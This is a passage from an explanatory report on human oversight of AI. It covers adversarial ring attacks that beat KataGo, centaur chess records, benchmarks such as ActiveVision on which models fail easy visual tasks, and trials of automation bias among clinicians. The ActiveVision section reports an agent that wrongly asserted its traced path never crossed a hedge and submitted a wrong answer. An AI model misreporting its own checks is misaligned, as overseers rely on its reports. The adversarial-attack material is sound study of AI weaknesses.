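The figure also depends on the generous assumption that an omniscient observer chooses when a person steps in. Tseng and colleagues want programs to be "human-robust", which they define by imagining that this observer can, at any point, ask a person of ordinary skill to make some of the program's decisions. If the person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result than the program, the program isn't human-robust. Every program they tested failed this standard.

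They explain that the observer has to be omniscient because a person who chose when to step in would have to either foresee the program's failures, which is often unrealistic, or play better than the program everywhere. So the near-100% figure describes how well an amateur would do if someone stopped the game at the right moment and asked for a move. It isn't a catch rate, because a real overseer also has to notice when to step in.

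### Is KataGo superhuman?

The attacks started an argument about the word "superhuman". A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong was titled "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs". KataGo is not superhuman if the word means that no person can reliably beat it, since Pelrine did so repeatedly without help. But it easily qualifies if the word means playing ordinary games better than any person does.

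A match in July 2026 gives some idea of KataGo's strength in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but he was given a two-stone handicap. He began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and had to stop calculating while he thought, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. He still lost the first game badly, and said afterwards that he would have been happy to win one.

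Knowing where KataGo fails helped much more than being good at Go. Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone head start and won by carefully protecting his lead, with no sign of a ring trap. Pelrine, a far weaker player who knew the program's weakness, gave a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and won.

Which definition of "superhuman" we use matters little for oversight. Under either one, the Go results show that programs well above the best human level can still make mistakes people can recognize, and that more search and training don't necessarily remove them. Wang and colleagues warn that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the finding may not apply to other systems.

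### What a watcher would have had to do

Nobody in these experiments was asked to watch a game and intervene, but we can imagine an amateur watching KataGo play the typical game described above, with the power to replace its moves.

The watcher would have had more than 50 chances to ask whether the big group was safe, one on each of KataGo's turns between move 74, when the attacker began to close in, and move 189. The information was all on the board, so in the terms used earlier, the error was visible and, in this imagined game, a person was looking.

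But the watcher couldn't have waited for KataGo's win estimate to fall. Wang and colleagues examined 25 games that KataGo lost at a lower level of search and 25 that it lost at ten million visits. Its last chance to save the game came on average about six moves before the capture in the first set and about eight in the second. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, so calling in a person only when KataGo's confidence fell would usually have been too late.

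The watcher would also have had to distrust a program that is nearly always right. Strong programs often leave a threatened group alone because they have calculated that it can survive. 羊城晚报 says that when an AI ignores an unsettled group, its human opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready, and that this affects how people play against it. But KataGo also ignored the ring when it had no answer. The blunder looks just like deep calculation from outside, and an experienced watcher who had often seen KataGo proved right might have been the least likely to object. Deferring to KataGo here would be over-reliance, though it would be good judgement in ordinary games.

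In Go, at least, a needless objection often does little harm. Adding a defensive move to a group that was already safe wastes a turn, but KataGo was usually far ahead by the time the trap closed. Suppose a wasted turn would lose the game once in 200 times, and a necessary defence would always save it. Defending is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.5%. In a close game, where a wasted turn might lose half the time, the chance of danger would have to be above a third.

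A crude rule such as "when far ahead, make your big groups safe" could have stopped many of these attacks, even if no one understood them. An early, weaker version of KataGo may have done something similar. Wang and colleagues noticed that it survived one of the adversary's attacks more often than later versions did, and they think this was because it was more inclined to make defensive moves when ahead, as human beginners are. The rule works because the margin of victory doesn't matter in Go, so a player who is far ahead can give up points for safety. Few overseers in other fields can add a precaution while giving up so little.

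It would be easier still for a watcher who already knew about rings. Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily tell novices how to defend against the ring attack. A short program could even look for large rings and call a person when one appears. This routing wouldn't depend on KataGo's confidence, but it would miss the gift attack, which doesn't need a ring.

An attacker that had to get past both KataGo and a human watcher might well find traps that neither could see. The adversaries trained only against programs, so they had nothing to gain from hiding their plans from people, but they did learn to hide them from search. In the games at ten million visits, the fatal mistake came more moves before the capture than in the games with less search, and the positions were more complicated.

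Researchers could settle much of this by showing amateurs a mixture of ordinary games and attacks as they unfold, and letting them replace a move whenever they liked. Half of the amateurs would also see KataGo's win estimate. The experiment would measure how often amateurs catch real mistakes and how often they raise false alarms, and comparing the two halves would show how much a confident estimate discourages people from intervening. Most of the games would have to be ordinary, so that the amateurs weren't expecting a trap.

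## Chess: the record of people playing with engines

Chess players have done the imaginary Go watcher's job since 1998, often for prize money. Over the same years, chess programs went from about the world champion's level to far beyond any human's, so the results show how the human contribution changes as the capability gap grows.

A chess engine is a program that searches possible sequences of moves, scores the resulting positions and recommends a move. In advanced chess, each player has an engine's help but makes the final decisions. A person playing this way is called a centaur. Freestyle chess also allows teams of people, several engines, databases and any other help.

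### From León to New Hampshire

Garry Kasparov came up with advanced chess after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He played the first match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. *Chess* (Polhill, 1998), a scathing newspaper column, reported that Kasparov won. The Independent reported a year later that the match was a 3–3 draw and that Kasparov then won a play-off of fast games without computers. Either way, the match is weak evidence about oversight, because no engine played alone for comparison.

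Some engines played alone in the freestyle tournaments that began in 2005 on the server of ChessBase, a chess software company. Two amateurs won the first tournament, four days after ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that the strongest player on the planet seemed to be a grandmaster with a computer.

They were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen of New Hampshire, who played as "ZackS". ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen 1381, which is ordinary club level. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two Hydra machines, purpose-built chess computers with 16 and 32 processors, had failed to reach the quarter-finals.

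In 2018 the writer James Bridle exaggerated the story, saying that "an average player paired with an average computer" can beat the most sophisticated supercomputer. The winners' own account, ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), does list three ordinary PCs, one with 256 megabytes of memory. But the players were average only when they played without engines. Stephen had tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of engine games, and both men knew in detail how each of their programs evaluated different kinds of position.

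The two club players of ZackS were the exception among the last four teams, since grandmasters led the other three. Two years later, a rating list in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) ranked ZackS 33rd after 65 games. That is a very good record for two club players, but it doesn't prove that skill with engines beats everything else.

### What the people did

Cramton and Stephen usually started with three candidate moves or fewer, taken from their own experience or from moves that several engines agreed on. Each then explored different lines with the engines. When either player found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two programs, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

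Engines score positions on different scales, so a player comparing them can't simply pick the higher score. According to *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Stockfish's scores tend to be about 50–60% higher than Rybka's for the same position.

The two men sometimes overruled the engines. At move 23 of the decisive game, nearly every engine preferred a quiet pawn move. They moved their queen instead, because Black would then have to misplace his own queen to advance his central pawns. A few moves later Fritz still rated Black's position as slightly better, but they went on to win. One win doesn't show that the queen move was better. In an earlier match they failed to reach a clear conclusion about a complicated position, chose a poor bishop move and nearly lost.

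### A horizon and a fortress

An engine can search only a limited number of moves ahead, so a decisive event just beyond that limit doesn't affect its score. Players call this the horizon effect. Nickel describes a clear case from the 2007 final, in which a centaur team called Flyingfatman faced Mission Control, a Rybka engine running on 32 processors with no human help.

White, the centaur, had given up three pawns for an attack. At move 24 the team moved a bishop to attack Black's queen, and on the next move it sacrificed a rook to draw out Black's king. Mission Control, playing Black, resigned a move later. The attack worked only because, at move 30, White could have let Black take another rook in exchange for a knight, leaving Black's king with no defence. Before move 24 this exchange was beyond Mission Control's horizon. The team found the idea by steering its own engine's search down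 the right line in a short session.

Few people could have seen that attack unaided, so it wasn't a human-legible failure. The people contributed a good guess about where to look.

Fortresses are closer to common sense. A fortress is a defence that the stronger side can't break, however large its advantage looks. Suppose White has a king, a bishop that moves on light squares, and a pawn on the h-file, at the right-hand edge of the board. Black has only a king, on h8, the dark corner square the pawn must reach to become a queen. A bishop is usually counted as three pawns, so White is four pawns ahead, which normally wins easily.

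But White can't force Black's king away from the corner. The bishop can never attack h8, because it is a dark square, and White's king can't guard h8 without standing next to Black's king, which the rules forbid. So whenever Black's king steps out, it can step back in. If White controls every square around h8 while Black's king is there, Black has no legal move but isn't in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate.

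Anyone who knows the rules can follow this argument, and it holds for any number of moves. An engine that only searches and counts material will find White four pawns ahead after two moves and still four pawns ahead after twenty. Programmers fixed this ending with tablebases, databases that hold the correct result for every position with only a few pieces. Cramton and Stephen's two better computers had all the five-piece tables in 2005, and this position has only four pieces.

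The tables don't cover larger fortresses, which have many pieces and locked pawns. An early version of Leela, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself, still had trouble with them. According to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*, the grandmaster Andrew Tang lost every slower game of a match against it, then drew three of eight one-minute games, using fortresses in all three draws.

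Later engines still have some of these problems. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) mentions collections of peculiar positions that are hard for superhuman programs but that people can solve by reasoning. It also cites a method that improves results on these positions by combining several different programs. If that works well enough, a team may no longer need a person to recognise a fortress.

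### Engines start to win alone

Shoresh and Loewenstein write that centaurs consistently took first place in the eight freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, but reports from the time show more mixed results. Most of these reports are by Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who promoted the tournaments and also played in them. From 2006, most tournaments had a large qualifying event and then a small final, and engines without human help won two of the qualifying events.

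| Event | Best engine playing alone | Best human–engine team |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 tournament | out before the last four | 1st |
| 2006 qualifying event | 1st | 2nd or 3rd |
| 2006 final | possibly 1st | 1st or 2nd |
| 2007 qualifying event | 1st | 2nd (engine alone until the last day) |
| 2007 final | 6th | 1st |
| 2017 Ultimate Challenge | 1st | 3rd |

The uncertainty about 2006 is whether Zor_champ, the team built around Hydra that won the final, played without human help. The announcement that introduces Nickel (2006), in *Freestyle tournament*, counts four pure engines among the eight finalists, which is right only if Zor_champ was one of them. But Nickel (2008), in *Freestyle*, describes the team as experienced in correspondence chess, so people may have helped choose its moves.

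In the 2006 qualifying event, a Rybka engine on one ordinary PC scored 7.5 out of 8 and finished a point and a half ahead of the field. Nearly 100 of the 146 entrants were centaurs (people playing with engines). Nickel suggests that the shorter thinking time may have favoured engines. The 2007 event allowed more time. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half of the 112 entrants let their engines play automatically. These entrants took five of the ten places in the final, so if hardware was similar on both sides, human help made no difference to the chance of qualifying.

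Centaurs then took the top places in the 2007 final, but even this is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the three teams that tied for second, half a point behind the winner, let its engine play alone in seven of its nine games. With 62% of the games drawn, luck typically moves a player's nine-game total by about 0.9 points either way. Mission Control's two-point deficit could therefore easily have been bad luck.

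The successful teams shared advantages besides human judgement. According to Nickel, the first seven champions all had strong hardware, good opening preparation and advanced knowledge of engines, while only three had a titled player. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, whose analysis Shoresh and Loewenstein cite, found no relationship between people's results in ordinary tournaments and their results as centaurs. Nickel also reports that Viswanathan Anand, then world champion, said in 2007 that it was already quite difficult in fast games to find better moves than the computer's.

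Centaurs were still winning in 2014, when a team led by Anson Williams won a two-month freestyle event for 30 players (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Nickel reports in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) that the field included specialists in pure computer chess. But in 2017 an engine won the Ultimate Challenge, another freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third. Gwern's estimate that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade fits these dates fairly well.

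People also lost games in ways that had nothing to do with chess judgement. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists freestyle games in which players entered the wrong move, left the board while their position was playable, or resigned under time pressure because they wrongly assumed they had blundered. An engine bug decided one of the listed games. But when a person is unlikely to improve the engine's moves, even rare human slips like these can make the team weaker than the engine alone.

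### Does anyone still add anything in correspondence chess?

Human help should be most useful when there is plenty of time. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the international federation, the ICCF, lets them use engines. In 2005, Nickel beat Hydra with two wins and a draw in a correspondence match that lasted many months.

In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth in the United States, said that a player with a powerful computer can get a fairly decent rating by copying the engine, but won't reach the top that way. Morrow played out the engine's plans, made it examine moves that neither he nor the engine had considered, and didn't always choose the move with the highest score. He had used the same computer since 2008, so his results can't have come from superior hardware.

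Jon Edwards, who became correspondence world champion in 2022, says the key is long-term planning, which he thinks computers do badly. In one game of the final he spent 38 moves manoeuvring to force his opponent to advance a pawn one square, and he says no computer would have found the sequence.

He didn't win that game, though. He won only two games in the final, one because his opponent entered the wrong move and the other because his opponent withdrew from the tournament, and he drew the rest. Sceptics conclude that the engines decide everything and that people contribute at most computing power and care in entering moves. One commenter on Nastasio's interview asked when anyone had last won a game at that level.

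Draws were becoming more common in freestyle chess too. According to ChessBase, they made up 55% of games in the 2008 qualifying event, up from about 50% in earlier events with the same time limit, and the share of games that ended within 30 moves doubled to 20%. Morrow thought that correspondence players would soon be able to prepare a set of safe openings and never lose.

A draw could mean that the person added nothing, or that the person's moves were better but the opponent's engine was still good enough to hold the position. Even if no engine could have found Edwards's 38-move plan, it gained him no extra points. The sceptics also go too far when they argue that a plan no superhuman engine would consider must be bad, because the 2007 game shows that strong engines can miss good plans beyond their search horizon.

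The disagreement is partly about what counts as a human contribution. Much of what Morrow describes is research into openings and particular opponents' habits, done before the game. This research can win games without anyone catching an engine's mistake during play. To separate preparation from catching mistakes, organisers could give a champion and a novice the same engine, hardware and opening files, and have each play a long series of games. The games would have to start from unbalanced positions, since otherwise nearly all of them might be drawn.

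### The Maia–Leela experiment

Shoresh and Loewenstein studied the problem with two programs, Maia and Leela. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained Maia on human games to predict the moves people make. The version in the experiment was rated 1900, the level of a strong club player, and it matches human moves more than half the time. It was paired with Leela, which was trained without human games. Neither program searched ahead.

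Maia and Leela played as a team against Stockfish. When they recommended the same move, the team played it, and when they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. Each manager's team played 1,000 games. The scores below count a draw as half a win and come from the version of the experiment in which Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Who chose the move | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
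| Maia alone | 40% |
| Expert: a strong engine with minimal search | 48% |
| Expert: the same engine with more search, at best | 50% |
| Manager trained on the two partners' results | 54% |
| Near-ideal manager | 80% |

The near-ideal manager simulated the rest of the game after each of the two moves, knowing exactly how Stockfish would reply. Its results show how much the team could gain from good choices. The best realistic manager achieved only about 36% of that gain.

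More expertise barely helped the manager. With deep search, the expert engine would have scored 94% playing Stockfish itself, but as a manager it got no more than 50%. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it picked moves that would be good if an expert played the rest of the game, but Maia and Leela had to play it. The trained manager saw only the position, not the two recommended moves, and learned from thousands of results which partner tended to do better in which positions.

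The researchers then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, matched against stronger opponents. The expert and the trained manager both still improved on Leela alone with the weakest of these versions, but neither did with the other two. The near-ideal manager still found large gains while rarely choosing Maia's move. So even when the partners were very unequal, Maia was still right in a few important positions, but the realistic managers failed to identify them.

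That fits the break-even condition, which becomes harder to meet as the stronger partner's errors become rarer. The researchers also found no simple rule for deciding which partner to trust. Experiments in the 1980s had found that machines were better at tactics and people at judging pawn structures. In the new data, however, no single feature of the position, such as the number of pieces or the safety of the king, was much help in deciding whom to trust. A simple weighted combination of the features did no better, and chose the same partner every time.

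The 80% figure probably overstates what human judgement could add. A manager with advance access to Stockfish's replies can choose a move because this particular opponent will answer it badly, even if it isn't the better move. The experiment also included no team of two different engines for comparison, so some of the gain may come from having a second source of moves, whatever it is. Maia only imitates the moves people choose, and can't explain that a position is a fortress or ask an engine to look deeper.

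### Reading tournament results

Tournaments test people and engines as teams, with money at stake and opponents who punish mistakes, which makes them more realistic than most experiments on oversight. But the final score doesn't show how often a person overruled the engine, or how often they were right to. A team could correct ten of its engine's moves, spoil ten others and finish where the engine would have finished alone.

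Researchers could recover part of this from the surviving games. They could run the engines of the time on every position, find the moves where a team departed from the engines' advice, and use a much stronger modern engine to judge who was right. This would give a rough catch rate and false-alarm rate for the objections that people acted on, but it would miss every objection that someone dropped because the engine's score looked convincing.

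Chess players also learn within hours whether a decision worked. A legal brief or a research summary has no opponent who will exploit its weakest point and no final score, so people who wrongly overrule an AI system may never find out.

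## Tests that people find easy and AI models fail

KataGo and chess engines each play one game, and their odd mistakes may come from how they learned it. The AI models that people now check at work answer questions about almost anything. To look for mistakes that people can recognize in these models, researchers build benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) from questions that ordinary people find easy. It has become hard to write easy text-only questions that models get wrong. Models still have a lot of trouble with pictures, though, and they may also fail a question they got right earlier.

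### Text puzzles go out of date

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, with more than 200 questions on space and time, social situations and trick wording. In a question of this style, someone might leave five ice lollies on a sunny windowsill, add two more at noon and come back in the evening, and the test-taker has to work out how many are still frozen. Adding the numbers gives seven, but most people would realise that the lollies had melted and answer none.

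The test's makers said that people with a high-school education outperform the best models on it. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and for a time the top model was Claude Fable, at 81.9%. By December 2026, the makers had crossed out the statement that people outperform every model, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in the page's heading. Even before then, the 1.8-point human lead was unconvincing because only nine people had been tested.

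Models still make some simple mistakes in text. A model that scores 82% gets nearly one question in five wrong, and most people may get some of those right. But someone who learned to check models by reading about their famous blunders would soon be looking for mistakes that models no longer make.

### Following a path through a picture

In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in vision. Their benchmark, ActiveVision, has 17 kinds of task with five pictures each, for 85 questions in total. Each task involves counting things scattered across a picture, following a path, or comparing shapes in different places.

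In one task, the test-taker sees a hedge maze with lettered openings around its border and must name the two openings that a path connects. A person can start at one opening and follow the corridor, backing out of dead ends. All three human participants solved all five mazes. Of the six models that the team tested without tools, only Claude Opus 4.7 solved any, and it solved one.

For each picture, a program first drew an exact diagram, so the researchers knew the answer. An image generator then redrew the diagram as a realistic photograph. The generator could have spoiled a maze by closing a gap in a hedge, but the human scores suggest this rarely happened.

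The team also ran three of the models as agents that could write and run their own image-processing code.

| | Correct without tools | Correct with code | Average time per question with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% | 12.5 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% | 13.9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% | 14.7 minutes |
| Three people | 96.1% | – | – |

The people needed about 34 seconds per question.

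Without tools, the models counted too few objects, and the shortfall grew as the pictures became more crowded. On three tasks that required listing what lies along a path, they usually lost the path within the first step or two and never got a whole list right. Extra reasoning helped little. Switching GPT-5.5 from the lowest effort setting to the highest raised its score from 2.4% to 10.6% and made each question cost nearly a hundred times as much. At the lowest setting, it scored just as well without the picture.

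Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how people look at pictures. Someone following a rope through a tangle keeps looking back at the picture and uses what they see to decide where to look next. Models convert a picture once into a fixed series of numerical codes. A model could keep returning to different parts of that series as it reasons, but current models seem to do this badly, judging by their scores. The researchers designed every task so that a short description of the picture wouldn't contain the answer.

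The scores date from July 2026, before GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, so they may no longer describe the best models. Each task also has only five pictures, so a model that solves one maze isn't clearly better at mazes than one that solves none. But the gap between 96% and 11% over the whole set is far too large to be due to the choice of pictures.

### Agents that trust their own tools

Code helped most when an agent could use it instead of looking. For example, an agent can compare two shapes by cropping them out and measuring them. Code helped much less with following paths. GPT-5.5 got only one of 25 such questions right even with code, and none of the three agents ever correctly counted the loops in a tangle.

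The agents failed partly because they didn't notice when their code went wrong. In one maze, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned the picture into a black-and-white map of walls and corridors, then marked in red everything reachable from one opening. The map showed a shadowed piece of hedge as a corridor, so the red ran through the hedge and came out at the wrong opening. The agent looked at the coloured picture, wrote that the red area never crossed a hedge, and submitted the wrong answer.

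In another case, an agent's code was tracing one strand through a tangle when it jumped to a different strand and then stopped early, and the agent noticed neither mistake. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "a model that cannot see cannot tell when its code is wrong." They give examples but don't report how often agents missed such errors, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining gap these missed errors account for.

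If the agent in the maze reports only the two letters, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If it also shows the red path, a person can see at a glance that the path goes through a hedge.

A second model with the same weakness may be a poor substitute for that person. Two of the tasks involve finding which parts of a pair of pictures differ, much like an inspector's job. At its three highest effort settings, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference and reported no false ones, so its catch rate and false-alarm rate were both zero.

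### Right once, but not every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether models that can answer easy questions do so reliably. They started with social media posts about new models' elementary errors, identified the abilities involved, and wrote new questions to test each one. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

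At least one of five models had to fail each original question at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and so simple that a leading model's failure would look absurd. The team then added three variations on each question, changing the wording, objects or layout. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and Google keeps 432 of the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

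The best five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When one correct answer in four tries was enough, they scored 100%. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, the same five averaged 85.8%.

Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8% on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. The models could not use web search or code. Four days after the launch, the public leaderboard still showed the same order.

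Astra's errors cluster in a few families. It got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If the 2.2% of answers it got wrong had been spread at random, it would have done so in only about 70% (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). Its errors all fall in the other 7.6%, about ten families, where it got roughly 29% of its answers wrong.

An overseer who knew which kinds of question those were could check them closely and mostly leave the rest alone. An overseer who doesn't know can still ask the same question several times. If the question has only one right answer and the model gives different answers, the overseer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing which answer is right. Repetition won't expose an error that the model makes every time, however, and a person who sees only one answer has no sign that the model might answer differently if asked again.

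Small error rates also matter more when a model acts in many steps. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with these scores can still fail most multi-step tasks. If a model got each step right 97% of the time, and its errors were random and never corrected, it would fail a 23-step task about half the time. Someone who checks only the final result may never see the simple mistake that caused the failure.

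### Mostly vision, but not only

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. Rojas attributes 31% of the wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions or paths, and 23% to miscounted objects. The models in ActiveVision had trouble with the same things.

The 73% makes vision look somewhat worse than it is, because 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include a picture. If the other 27% of errors all came from text questions, the error rate would be about twice as high on questions with pictures. The ratio would be larger if some of those errors came from picture questions. Text questions still cause some failures. For example, the test includes questions that require following a rule exactly or obeying an unusual formatting instruction.

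The models that fail these questions can be very good at other things. Kelly and colleagues contrast the failures with recent AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, and on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Performance is also uneven within vision. Without tools, GPT-5.5 correctly counted the copies of a dot pattern in three of five ActiveVision pictures, while the people averaged 4.3 out of five. It failed all five pictures of tangled loops, which the people found easier and always got right.

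These models often fail at a task even though they can do a harder one of the same kind. People don't usually expect this of someone who can do the harder task, so it is hard for overseers to guess where to look for mistakes.

### How much could a person add?

The accuracy scores set limits on the opportunity and the risk, even without a record of which questions the person and the AI each got right. For example, the opportunity is at least the person's accuracy minus the AI's and at most the AI's error rate.

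| Test and system | People correct | AI correct | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveVision, GPT-5.5 without tools | 96.1% | 10.6% | 85.5–89.4% | 0–3.9% |
| ActiveVision, Claude Fable 5 with code | 96.1% | 50.6% | 45.5–49.4% | 0–3.9% |
| SimpleBench, Claude Fable | 83.7% | 81.9% | 1.8–18.1% | 0–16.3% |
| Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra | 90.8% | 97.8% | 0–2.2% | 7.0–9.2% |

People do better than the models on ActiveVision, even though the models beat most people at mathematics and programming. Someone who answered every question themselves and always used their own answer instead of the AI's would correct at least 45 wrong answers in every 100 questions and replace at most four right answers with wrong ones. On SimpleBench, people and models score so similarly that we can infer almost nothing from the scores about how many of the AI's mistakes people could correct.

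The last row is surprising because the questions in Humanity's First Exam are supposed to be easy for people. Faisal reports that at least three of four raters got each original question right, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt. This means that on about 37% of the original questions, one of the four raters was wrong. People misread signs and lose count too, and Astra now makes these mistakes less often. A person who overruled Astra whenever they disagreed would make its answers worse.

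The comparison isn't exact, because the human figure covers only the original questions, while Astra's also covers the variations. The human figure also describes a single person on a single attempt. Someone who recounts the mugs when their answer differs from Astra's might fix most of their mistakes before objecting, and would then be a much better check on Astra than 90.8% suggests.

### An easy question can hide its wrong answer

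A wrong answer to an easy question doesn't necessarily look wrong. If a model reports that five mugs have no steam when the correct number is four, the mistake is obvious only to someone who has counted. Checking 500 ActiveVision answers at 34 seconds each would take more than four and a half hours, and few people would be as careful with the last picture as with the first.

The people in these tests also worked without seeing an AI answer, so the opportunity in the table isn't a catch rate. Over-reliance could lower the catch rate, but seeing the AI's answer could also raise it. For example, a path drawn in red might help someone spot the AI's error in a maze they would have got wrong alone.

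The scores also don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Kelly's team kept only questions that some model had failed, though this was a weak filter, since one wrong answer in 20 was enough. Zhang's team chose tasks that need repeated looking, though it didn't select pictures for having made models fail. Such tasks exist outside the laboratory too, and Zhang and colleagues mention comparing heart traces and inspecting wiring. How much the weakness matters depends on how much of a model's work involves such tasks, so it may hardly matter to someone who uses a model only to draft letters.

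The human samples are also small. ActiveVision's 96.1% is the average for three people, who scored 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%. Their results show that people can do the tasks, but provide little evidence of how scores would vary across the public or how well a tired employee would do when approving the model's answers as a job.

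## Medicine: trials of clinicians given wrong AI advice

The people who solved the mazes and counted the mugs worked without AI advice, but medical researchers have studied how competent people respond when that advice is wrong. They collect cases with known answers, add advice from a real or simulated AI system, make some of it wrong, and compare how clinicians do with good and bad advice. The results vary widely. Radiologists misrated most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, while intensive-care doctors stopped five out of six dangerous prescriptions.

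### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis.

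| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of these mammograms right.

The main weakness is that nobody read the mammograms without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The gap between the columns therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 50 points. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered it by 20 points, and the rest of the gap is help from right suggestions.

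Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) made this comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cases less often and more briefly. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the same people had found many of these cancers alone. A missing mark was enough to cause it, without any false statement from the AI. But ten readers is a small sample, and the researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see.

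Some trainees have resisted wrong advice almost completely. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. For each case, some residents saw a sensible estimate and the others saw a badly wrong one. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sensible and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cases of cancer, the figures were 92% and 48%. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with sensible ones (90.7%).

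These residents read written descriptions of the images, which may explain why the advanced ones did so much better than the veterans in the mammogram experiment. Anyone who knows the terms can see that a description of a suspicious lump contradicts a low risk estimate. Someone reading a mammogram must first decide what the image shows, and the AI's suggestion may influence that decision. The residents' cases were also synthetic, and each group had only ten residents, so the finding that advanced training protects people needs a larger test.

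### Doctors trained to use AI

In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice on three of the cases.

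Three physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) reports that the group given sound advice scored 84.9% and the group given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20.

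The 14-point loss probably understates the effect of a wrong answer on someone who reads it. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the average loss on those cases was 28 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the others can't have been misled by it.

However, no group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether physicians with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Correct advice made correct decisions much more likely, and wrong advice lowered accuracy to well below the baseline.

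### A flaw in plain view

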